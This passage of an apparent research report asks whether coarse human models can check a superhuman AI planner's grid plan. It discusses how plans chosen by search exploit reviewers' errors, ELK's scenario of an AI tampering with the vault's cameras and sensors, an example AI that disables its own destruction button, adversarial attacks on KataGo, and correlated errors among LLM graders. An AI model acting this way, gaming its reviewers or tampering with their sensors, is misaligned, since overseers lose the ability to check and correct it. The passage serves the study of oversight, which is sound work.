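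Knutsen and colleagues add that today's would-be autocrats avoid actions that are easy to document. Facts such as changes to term limits also need interpretation. Rafael Correa removed term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of centralising power. Even for supposedly factual data about elections, pairs of coders agreed only 83 per cent of the time on average.

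The reply makes it unlikely that a simple shift in mood explains the whole decline. *Expert bias and democratic erosion* also found that experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, though all of them could share a bias. Little and Meng say in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they meant to provoke a debate about measurement, not to settle the question.

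The two measures have little in common, which is the more important finding for the reviewer. V-Dem's score has a correlation of 0.56 with Little and Meng's index in countries that V-Dem scores below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.16 in more democratic countries. Squaring these figures suggests that one measure explains about 31 per cent of the variation in the other in the first group and 3 per cent in the second. The measures differ partly because they reflect different ideas of control. Little and Meng's index is mainly about elections, while V-Dem's also covers freedom of expression and association.

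Experts can disagree even about one country at one time. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 political scientists about the United States in July 2026. Fifty-five per cent said it had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41 per cent said its elections were unfair and the checks weak.

Precise definitions only partly solve the problem. Bright Line Watch also wrote detailed criteria for dozens of events that would threaten democracy, and compared human and AI forecasts of them. The correlation between the two sets of forecasts was only 0.30 for 2025–26, largely because the forecasters disagreed about whether past events already met the criteria. For 2027–28, when nothing had happened yet, it was 0.88, or 0.65 excluding events that had already occurred in the earlier period. The human forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that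 a senior military leader would run for office or take a civilian executive post. A former vice admiral had already filed as a candidate, but few forecasters had noticed, although this was public information.

### What would happen if someone tried

Control depends on what would happen if someone tried to use it, so records of past events may not show who has it. For example, V-Dem had classified Hungary under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán as an "electoral autocracy", according to CIVICUS Lens' *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy*. Orbán lost an election in April 2026, after 16 years in power, and conceded the same night (Mother Jones, 2026).

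The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) treats the result as proof that Hungary had never been an autocracy. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) replies, in effect, that the ruling party held competitive elections but repeatedly changed the rules in its own favour, and that a well-organised opposition can sometimes defeat such a government. Earlier records could not show whether Orbán would leave after losing this vote. The election settled that, but not how much harder the rule changes had made it to remove him, which depends on how elections under fairer rules would have gone.

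The off switch for the grid's software presents the same problem, and a few shutdown drills would do little to solve it. Suppose the operators press the switch three times and it works each time. A switch that fails 63 per cent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing all three drills. To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent by the same standard, the operators would need 59 successes in a row.

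People who expect the switch to fail may never press it, so a record with no failed attempts could mean either that the switch works or that everyone has given up on it.

### Measuring power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formal measure that makes this "what if" explicit. For each goal *g* that a person might have, *C*(*g*) is the chance that they would achieve it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

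*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²,

where the sum covers all possible goals. Squaring the chances gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. Someone who can reliably choose among *k* outcomes has log₂ *k* bits of power.

Suppose the grid operators have two possible goals, keeping the software on and turning it off. The software is on now, so the first goal has a chance of 1. If the switch always works and acts almost at once, the second goal also has a chance of 1. The operators then have log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit of power. If the switch works half the time, they have log₂(1 + 0.25), or 0.32 bits, and if it never works, they have none.

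The measure requires a list of possible goals, a model of how people would pursue each one, the AI system's rule for choosing actions, and the probability of every result, but nobody needs to know what the operators want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes how to compute an earlier version from a given world model. But someone has to supply that model, and for the grid it must already include the chance that the switch works. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking".

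The result also depends on how finely one divides the goals. If "off" were split into "off with hospitals still supplied" and "off everywhere", operators who could reliably achieve either would have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, with no change to the equipment. The measure may differ from what the reviewer means by control. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simplified examples, an AI system that tries to increase human power usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end its help. A reviewer who wants to be able to remove the grid's software for good would count this as a loss of control.

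### From past records to future consequences

The world records deaths most redundantly, wealth less so and control least. A death ends everything a person does, so it affects many separate records. Wealth leaves visible traces in buildings and possessions, but a large part of it exists only in accounts and contracts. Control often leaves clear evidence only when someone uses or challenges it.

How the three variables rank in redundancy depends on the exact question. Many sources record who holds a country's highest office, while no source directly records how many deaths a policy caused. For all three variables, the reviewer needs facts that are recorded less redundantly than those in most records: how many deaths the plan causes, which households gain or lose, and whether the operators could stop the software against resistance.

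The reviewer also needs to know about the future, and existing records can be a poor guide to it. Zheng and colleagues tested how well an earlier census represented wealth about ten years later. In Malawi, it explained 42 per cent of the variation. In Mozambique, its squared errors were 1.71 times as large as those from assigning the later average to every area. The WHO team estimated 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021, which nobody could have read from the 2019 registers, and the grid's new off switch would have no past records to consult.

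Next year's death register and household survey may well agree, but the reviewer has to decide before either exists, with only predictions of what they will contain. Redundant records are more useful once a plan has started. If the reviewer first approved the plan for one region, separate counts of deaths there could reveal a large error within months, and surveys and satellite images could show changes in household wealth over several years. But the operators there might lose control of the software without any record showing it until they tried to turn it off.

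## Whether a simple model forecasts these variables as well as a detailed one

Even if the planner and the reviewer mean the same thing by "death" or "hardship", the forecasting step of the argument holds only if the reviewer's coarse model gets the numbers roughly right. That depends on whether the details it drops affect the future values of the variables it keeps.

### When a coarse variable predicts itself

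When a computer runs the instruction *c* = *a* + *b*, the new value of *c* depends on *a* and *b* and not on the exact state of each transistor. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use this example to introduce the idea of closure. A coarse variable is closed if its future depends only on coarse variables, so that nobody could forecast it better by looking at the dropped detail. Let *X* be the detailed state of a system and *Z* the coarse summary. Then *Z* is closed if

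I(past of *X*; future of *Z*) = I(past of *Z*; future of *Z*),

where I is mutual information and the future can be of any length.

The test is simpler for a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. A coarse model sorts the detailed states into groups, and the chain is lumpable if every state in a group has the same total chance of moving to each of the other groups. For example, if the coarse model merges two of three states, *a* and *b*, and leaves *c* separate, the condition is P(*c* | *a*) = P(*c* | *b*). When this holds, someone who knows only the current group can forecast the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state.

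Suppose the reviewer's coarse model sorts households into those that can pay their bills (group A) and those in hardship. A household in group A falls into hardship within a year with probability 0.1 if it has savings and 0.3 if it does not. These probabilities differ, so the groups are not lumpable. If half the households in group A have savings, the group's overall rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, and the records will keep matching this figure as long as the mix stays the same.

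Now suppose the grid plan requires every household to buy a battery and a control unit, which leaves 90 per cent of group A without savings. The rate becomes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.28, so 28,000 of the 100,000 households fall into hardship instead of 20,000. The coarse model still forecasts 20,000, because all 100,000 households are still in group A when the year begins.

### Detail that past records do not reveal

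The reviewer would have seen little sign of this error in past data. With an even mix, knowing whether a household has savings reduces the average uncertainty about its next year only from 0.72 bits to 0.68. The coarse model is nearly closed by that measure, yet its forecast under the plan is too low by 8 percentage points. A model that loses little information in ordinary conditions can still make a large error once a plan changes the mix.

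A household's history can partly make up for the missing detail. Households with savings are more likely to stay out of hardship, so if savings status lasts for years, a long period without hardship is evidence that a household has savings. After five years without hardship, 78 per cent of the households left in group A have savings, and their risk in the following year is 0.14. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* explains that dropping detailed variables generally makes forecasts depend on the past as well as the present. But if the plan has just used up everyone's savings, five years without hardship no longer suggest a lower risk.

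In other systems, even a complete history of the coarse variable doesn't help forecast it. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with four states, which works like a power line that is either on or off each hour. A hidden setting determines the line's state in the next hour, and then a fair coin toss picks a new setting. The on/off record looks like a series of fair coin tosses, but someone who could see and change the setting could predict the next hour perfectly and control the line. The coarse record follows a simple rule only because the hidden settings are evenly mixed.

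Rosas and colleagues point out that lumpability is the exception. Modellers can often restore closure, at least approximately, by adding variables. For households, the obvious remedy is to split group A by savings. A standard example in physics is a pair of models that treat a magnet as many tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Each tiny magnet responds to the average of all the others in the Curie–Weiss model, but only to its neighbours in the Ising model. According to *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025), the overall magnetisation is enough to describe how the Curie–Weiss model changes, but the Ising model needs further variables. Similarly, an average price might be enough if every household responded only to that average, but not if hardship spread from one street to the next.

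Symmetry is a general reason why some groupings are closed. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves that if exchanging certain detailed states leaves a system's behaviour unchanged, a coarse model can safely ignore the difference between them. The paper tests this on simulated networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings that followed these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size. A coarse model of the country can ignore which of two otherwise identical households has which surname, but it has to distinguish households with savings from those without, because exchanging them would change who falls into hardship.

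### Changing a total is different from observing it

A plan usually changes a coarse variable by changing some of its components, and the result can depend on which ones. In a simplified example, Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, suppose that blood contains two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but researchers measure only the total:

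| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In their imaginary population, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 per cent have high LDL. About 61 per cent of the people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease, so that is the right forecast for someone a doctor finds at that level. But it doesn't apply to someone whose diet brought them to that level, because their risk is 10 per cent if the diet produced high HDL and low LDL, and 80 per cent if it produced low HDL and high LDL.

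A randomised trial wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. It would measure the effect of whichever diet the researchers used, and the results wouldn't show that another diet could change total cholesterol by the same amount but have the opposite effect on heart disease. Something like this seems to have happened. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it.

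Spirtes and Scheines also describe a version in which both ways of reaching the medium level give a 30 per cent risk. Total cholesterol is then enough to forecast heart disease, but not another disease in the example that depends on HDL alone. A coarse variable can therefore be adequate for forecasting one consequence of a plan but not for another.

"Raise total wealth" is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to medium". Suppose an extra £1,000 lowers the chance of hardship by 2 percentage points for a household in the poorer half of a region and has no effect in the richer half. Three plans could each raise average wealth by £1,000:

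| Who gains | Fall in the region's hardship rate |
|---|---|
| Every household gains £1,000 | 1 percentage point |
| Poorer households gain £2,000 each | 2 percentage points |
| Richer households gain £2,000 each | None |

*A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) proves that in linear models, where effects add up, setting a group's average has a well-defined effect only if every way the plan may distribute the change within the group has the same effect. An equal change for everyone always has a well-defined effect, which is the average of the individual effects. The hourly electricity prices in the grid plan don't change everyone's wealth equally, since they favour households with batteries. The reviewer therefore can't work out what will happen to hardship from a forecast that total wealth will rise.

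The instruction is also ambiguous about how to set the total. *Lost in Aggregation* points out that an intervention on a total might fix each component directly or only require the components to add up to the right figure. For example, a government could hold a region's savings at a target by setting every household's balance, which would break the link between savings and wages. It could also top up the total while each household's balance still depended on its wages.

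Averages can make it unclear what causes what. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an abstract example that one can apply to electricity. Suppose that in the north the price affects demand, while in the south demand affects the price. Raising the average price by acting in the north changes average demand, but raising it by the same amount in the south does not. The paper suggests that many everyday claims about causes involve variables like these, and that it may be hard to find any conditions under which the claims hold consistently.

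### Which plans a coarse causal model covers

Researchers who study causal abstraction try to define when a coarse causal model can replace a detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention on an agreed list, the corresponding coarse intervention gives the same probabilities as intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result. A model based on total cholesterol fails this test, because two diets that count as the same coarse intervention lead to different risks.

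A coarse model that fails for a long list of interventions can be valid for a shorter one. If every patient has low HDL and diets can change only LDL, then medium total cholesterol always means a risk of 80 per cent. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) similarly argues that grouping variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. A coarse model is therefore valid only for particular kinds of plan, and a reviewer who has used it successfully for one kind can't assume that it will work for another.

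The reviewer also has to decide in advance what counts as a test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) includes an invented dialogue in which Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar sets a variable to 5. When he does so and gets a different result, she says he must have changed something else as well. She accepts his experiment only when it agrees with her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule like hers, any causal model that fits the existing data would pass every test. A reviewer whose coarse model had failed on an earlier plan could make the same excuse. To avoid this, the reviewer could write down, before seeing any results, which parts of the plan correspond to which changes in the model.

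Closure alone doesn't settle these questions. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a variable predicts its own future as well as the detailed description does, it also contains every distinction that matters for causing that future. But they warn that this guarantees anything about interventions only if the detailed description includes everything relevant. Lumpability is also limited, because it protects a forecast against a plan that changes the mix of states within a group, but not against one that changes the transition probabilities. If the hourly prices raised the risk of hardship to 0.4 for every household in group A, with or without savings, the groups would become lumpable, but a model fitted to the old records would still forecast 0.20.

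In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish valid coarse explanations of a system from broken ones. They took ten simulated systems with well-understood coarse explanations, then deliberately broke either the explanation or the system. Measures of how well an explanation fitted ordinary data, or of how much information it shared with the system, were unreliable. The only reliable measures used interventions, including interventions on the variables that the explanation left out. Méloux and colleagues' own measure passed every test and could give a stable result after as few as 30 interventions.

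Nobody can try the grid plan on a country 30 times, but a reviewer could apply the method to a detailed simulation. They could hold the number of households in group A constant, change how many have savings, and see whether the number in hardship changes. In the household example, this would show that the coarse model leaves out something important. But the test would miss anything the simulation also leaves out, and if the planner built the simulation, the reviewer would be relying on the planner again.

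### Simple climate models

Climate science offers the best-established case of simple models standing in for detailed ones. An Earth-system model divides the atmosphere and oceans into many thousands of cells and simulates how heat, air, water and carbon move between them. The simplest alternative has one equation for the planet's average warming *T*:

*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* − λ*T*.

Here *F* is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming, and *C* determines how quickly the planet warms. If doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.9 watts per square metre and λ is 1.3, the planet eventually warms by 3 °C. The simple models researchers use have more equations than this, but far fewer than an Earth-system model.

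These coarse models typically aim to reproduce the statistics that matter for decisions rather than the full evolution of the climate, as *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) explains. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2* adds that Earth-system models are too slow and too rigid to explore the full range of uncertainty on their own, whereas a simple model can run with many different settings.

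Simple models reliably approximate how global average temperature responds to emissions, according to *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025). Many researchers also use the global average to predict the climate of each region, which the same paper describes as an oversimplification. This method ignores where pollution enters the air, what kind of pollution it is and how earlier conditions continue to affect the climate. Sulphate particles, for example, cool the regions near their source more than the rest of the world. Two futures with the same global average temperature can therefore have different regional climates.

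*Machine learning emulators of dynamic global vegetation models* (2026) measured how accuracy changes with scale in a related problem. Vegetation models simulate how much carbon the land absorbs and releases. Machine-learning programs called emulators learned to imitate 19 of these models, and the researchers compared their output with that of the originals. One comparison used monthly anomalies, meaning departures from what is normal for the time of year:

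| Scale | Share of the variation in anomalies that the emulators reproduced |
|---|---|
| Whole world | 81% |
| Ten large regions | 32% in Africa to 75% in Oceania |
| Single grid cells | 30% |

The emulators scored much higher when the normal seasons were included, reproducing between 92 and 99.5 per cent of the variation in regional monthly values. Most of that variation was the predictable difference between summer and winter, which a table of past averages also captures. Likewise, a model's accurate forecast of the usual winter rise in deaths gives a reviewer little reason to trust its forecast of the deaths a plan adds.

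The emulators' advantage over past averages also varied from year to year. For yearly regional carbon uptake, their errors were smaller than those of the averages in 74 per cent of cases in 2022 but only 54 per cent in 2023.

Totals are easier to forecast partly because errors cancel. If a model's forecasts for 400 equally large districts each have an independent error of 20 per cent, the error in the total is about 20/√400, or 1 per cent. But if every forecast is also 5 per cent too low for the same reason, the total will still be about 5 per cent too low. Cancellation makes the reviewer's question about total deaths easier to answer than the question of which households lose wealth. It does not help with the question of control, because whether the operators can shut the software down is not a sum of many small quantities.

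Tuning limits what a reviewer can infer from the success of simple climate models. Researchers tune these models to match detailed ones, so they can inherit the detailed models' errors. If the reviewer tuned a coarse model to the planner's forecasts, its agreement with the planner would be no evidence that either was right. A tuned model can also fail outside the conditions used to tune it. If λ fell from 1.3 to 1.0 as the ice melted, the same doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause 3.9 °C of warming, but the one-equation model with λ fixed at 1.3 would forecast 3 °C.

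### Forecasts of pandemic deaths

Deaths from COVID-19 depend on people's behaviour as well as physics. Many research teams sent forecasts of these deaths to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Enhancing long-term forecasting* compared those forecasts with the forecasts of a deliberately simple model called SEIRb. The model sorts people into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, and lets the transmission rate change as people respond to the risk of death.

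The researchers fitted SEIRb to the data available on each of 46 dates between May 2020 and March 2021. From each date, they forecast weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead in 53 US states and territories. The simple model was about as accurate as the best models in the CDC's collection. Another study, *Model Complexity and Accuracy*, used only two equations and ordinary linear regression. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of highly publicised models, and its probabilities were among the most reliable.

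But matching a detailed model shows little if the detailed model forecasts poorly. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) studied forecasts of cases instead of deaths and found that about two-thirds of the models were no more accurate than assuming case numbers would stay the same. Medical Xpress's account of the study, *Dozens of COVID-19 forecasting models have been built. Did they actually help?* (2024), adds that no type of model was consistently best and that errors grew over time. Simple and detailed models may have performed similarly because neither had good enough data. A superhuman planner might get much more out of the detail than these teams did, and a simple model would then no longer forecast as well as a detailed one.

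The choice of variables mattered more than their number. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* fitted four models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. One model assumed a constant rate of transmission, while the other three let transmission fall as deaths rose. The models with changing behaviour fitted the data better in 18 of the 20 places. The constant model underestimated how easily the virus could spread, yet overestimated how many people would catch it.

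These two errors have the same cause. When people became more cautious, deaths stopped rising so fast, and the constant model interpreted this as a sign that the virus was not very infectious. But in a model with constant transmission, a wave ends only when too few people remain to infect. In the standard version, the share *z* of people who are eventually infected satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*),

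where *R*₀ is the number of people whom each case infects at the start. Even if *R*₀ is only 1.5, *z* is 58 per cent. If caution ends the wave much earlier, the model's forecast of total infections is far too high. The constant model had dropped a variable that the epidemic itself was changing, much as the grid plan changes households' savings.

*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi et al., 2025) compared a model that used detailed, real-time data on people's behaviour with two that represented people's reactions in equations. No model was best on every measure, but one of the equation-based models often matched or beat the data-driven one, including in forecasts of periods it had not been fitted to. This is encouraging for the reviewer because it suggests that a coarse model with the right extra variable can compete with a much richer one.

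All these comparisons measured how well a model forecast what happened under whatever policies governments adopted. The reviewer wants to know how the plan would change the outcome. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19* (2021), fitting a curve to past infections is useful for predicting the near future, but forecasting the effect of something like a mask mandate requires a model of how infections spread. Such a model needs a realistic mechanism, which often makes it much harder to estimate. A coarse model with an excellent record of forecasting deaths could therefore still be no guide to how many deaths a new plan would cause.

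### When a coarse forecast deserves trust

A coarse forecast can be good enough for a decision. In the household example, the rate of hardship lies between 0.1 and 0.3 whatever share of households has savings. If the reviewer would accept 30,000 households in hardship out of 100,000, they don't need to know the share with savings. If they would accept only 25,000, they need to be sure that no more than 75 per cent of households will lack savings. Similarly, when nobody has specified how an intervention will work, Spirtes and Scheines consider the full range of possible effects the most informative answer and a single figure misleading.

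The reviewer has good reason to trust a coarse forecast of what the grid plan will do if:

- changing the dropped details, as far as the plan could change them, never moves the forecast across the line between acceptable and unacceptable;
- the plan works through kinds of change that the model represents, and the reviewer recorded in advance how the two correspond;
- the model has beaten a forecast of no change for the same variable, over at least as long a period, in places that had made similar changes;
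- the plan keeps prices, weather-related demand and other important conditions within the range that the model has already handled.

A forecast of total deaths in an ordinary winter could plausibly meet these conditions. Records of deaths by age, temperature and type of heating go back decades, and other countries have changed how they charge for electricity. A forecast of who gains or loses wealth would need to separate households with savings or batteries from those without. Rare disasters are much harder to forecast, because there are few past cases to test against and, as with the entropy bounds, a model can score well on average and still fail completely on the event that matters.

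A simple model is less likely to match a detailed one in forecasting control than in forecasting the other two variables. Shutdown drills are weak evidence about an emergency, and no country has run its grid on this software, so the reviewer has no comparable cases. They would have to examine the software itself, which is the kind of detail a coarse model is supposed to let them ignore.

Even if a model meets all four conditions, its record of accuracy comes from plans that nobody chose for their effect on its forecasts. But a planner that searches many plans may find the ones where the model is wrong.

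## Plans selected because they score well with the reviewer

Suppose a planner drafts 1,000 versions of the grid plan, and every version would cause 400 deaths. The reviewer uses a coarse model to estimate the deaths from each version. The model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The model is right on average, and about two-thirds of its estimates are within 100 deaths of the truth. If the planner submits the version with the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about 76 deaths.

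### The best-looking of a thousand plans

The lowest of 1,000 such errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen plan looks 324 deaths safer than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Their simplest example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has only three equally good options, and the best-looking one already seems 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options:

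| Plans considered | Average overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

If the reviewer approves any plan with an estimate below 100 deaths, a version picked at random has about a 1 in 740 chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 versions passes is 74 per cent.

Real plans differ in how much harm they do, so selection also favours safer plans. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the overstatement as *m*√(*V*(1 − λ)), where *m* is the figure in the table, *V* is the variance of the errors and λ is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences. If λ is one half, the best of 1,000 plans looks safer than it is by 2.29 standard deviations of the errors, but it is also safer than the average plan by the same amount. The reviewer should therefore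 believe about half of its apparent advantage.

### Shared errors and predictable errors

Selection adds less error if the model makes similar errors on different plans, because an error that is the same for every plan can't affect which one looks best. If the errors on any two plans have a correlation of 0.9, the part that differs between plans has a standard deviation √0.1, or about 0.32, times that of the whole error. Selection then adds about 1.0 standard deviation of error instead of 3.24. The shared part of the error remains, and comparing the plans would not reveal it.

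The calculation also assumes that the planner finds favourable errors only by luck, in which case it would need to draft about a billion versions to find one that looks six standard deviations too safe. A planner that can work out the reviewer's estimates in advance can search for such a plan directly, and the error it can exploit is limited only by the largest mistake the model makes on any feasible plan.

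This can happen even if the planner does not intend to deceive. The coarse model of hardship in the previous section left out household savings. A planner told to minimise that model's forecast would have no reason to preserve savings, because using them up never makes the forecast worse. Selection would be less of a problem if the planner chose plans by its own, better forecast of the true harm, but the reviewer may have no way to confirm that it did.

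A good average record gives little protection against overrating the selected plan. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with a model that is accurate on average, randomly assigned past treatments, and separate data for checking the result. The model recommends a treatment at the extreme end of the scale and predicts a large benefit, but the real benefit is zero. The model's average error stays small because few past cases were that extreme.

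### A diamond that only appears to be there

Selection can mislead a reviewer even when every prediction is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate how good the forecasts look, and the system carries out the actions with the highest-rated forecast.

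Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others end with a fake in its place or with a camera that no longer shows the real room. The picture is the same in every case, so people give them all the same score.

The predictor can't forecast the picture correctly unless its calculations somehow reflect what happens to the camera. So the system contains the information people need, as the tracking step implies, but they still can't tell a safe diamond from a stolen one.

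Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter" that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can give reliable answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a reporter that translates the predictor's calculations gives the same answers as one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when the video would fool a person, so, as with labelled examples of deaths, the system may learn what people would say instead of what is true.

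Redundancy helps, because a camera, a scale and a guard together are harder to fool than a camera alone. If each independently missed one theft in ten, all three would miss the same theft only one time in a thousand. But this figure applies only to accidental failures. A search over many plans can find one that affects all three records at once, if such a plan exists.

Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because sensors might fail against a sufficiently capable system. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses the hope that people could use new sensors or experiments, perhaps designed with an AI's help, to expose tampering, and presents cases where ARC thinks this would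 fail.

The reviewer cares about the event itself, not the records of it. Suppose one version of the grid plan raises winter prices so much that many frail pensioners move abroad. If they die there, their deaths appear in neither the town's register nor its household survey. Nobody has falsified anything, and the two records still agree. A planner that chose plans by their effect on the two records would prefer this version to an otherwise identical one in which the pensioners died at home.

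### Groups of stones that Go programs misjudged

In the board game Go, a strong system has failed in situations that an opponent selected. Players take turns placing stones, and they capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that the opponent can't capture is alive. Whether large groups are alive often decides the game, so a strong player has to judge this well.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but could make only legal moves. It learned to steer games towards positions in which KataGo formed a large ring of stones and failed to protect it. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only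 one move before the attacker captured the ring.

The attacker was a weak Go player, and human amateurs beat it. People also found the positions fairly easy to read. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often different attackers won with this kind of strategy:

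| Program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, and the trained programs nearly always beat the old attackers. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program, but only 4 per cent when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 program and won 91 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move.

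These results limit what a reviewer can infer from a planner's general accuracy. KataGo predicted ordinary games extremely well but misjudged a basic variable that decides them. Large rings were probably rare in the games it played against itself, so training rarely penalized the error. A planner could similarly forecast most deaths accurately but badly misjudge a rare kind of blackout.

The results also show that a coarse human judgement can be better than a superhuman program's. A person can follow the ring around the board and see that it is running out of empty points. KataGo's judgement is still far better than any person's in ordinary positions, so this does not justify overruling the program in general. Human judgement is most useful as a separate check on positions unlike those in the program's training.

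In these games, KataGo is more like the reviewer than the planner, because the attacker was searching for KataGo's mistakes. A reviewer with a very capable AI assistant may therefore still approve bad plans, even if the assistant understands electricity grids better than the planner does.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An AI assistant is also a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

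In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. When they had nine models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Both comparisons of errors relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues caution that their correlations don't establish causes.

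A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows why this matters. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the planner and the reviewer's assistant each wrongly accept 10 per cent of false safety claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rises to 4.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found this average correlation between related models with one method of reading their internal activity. Using models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.26, which would lower the rate only to 3.3 per cent. In their tests, mixing families made little consistent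 difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. In the worst case they report for models' written answers, 37 per cent of the claims that both accepted were false.

Forecasts are closer to what the reviewer needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three leading companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

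Correlated errors also make unanimity less convincing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent ones. With φ at 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges as the models were.

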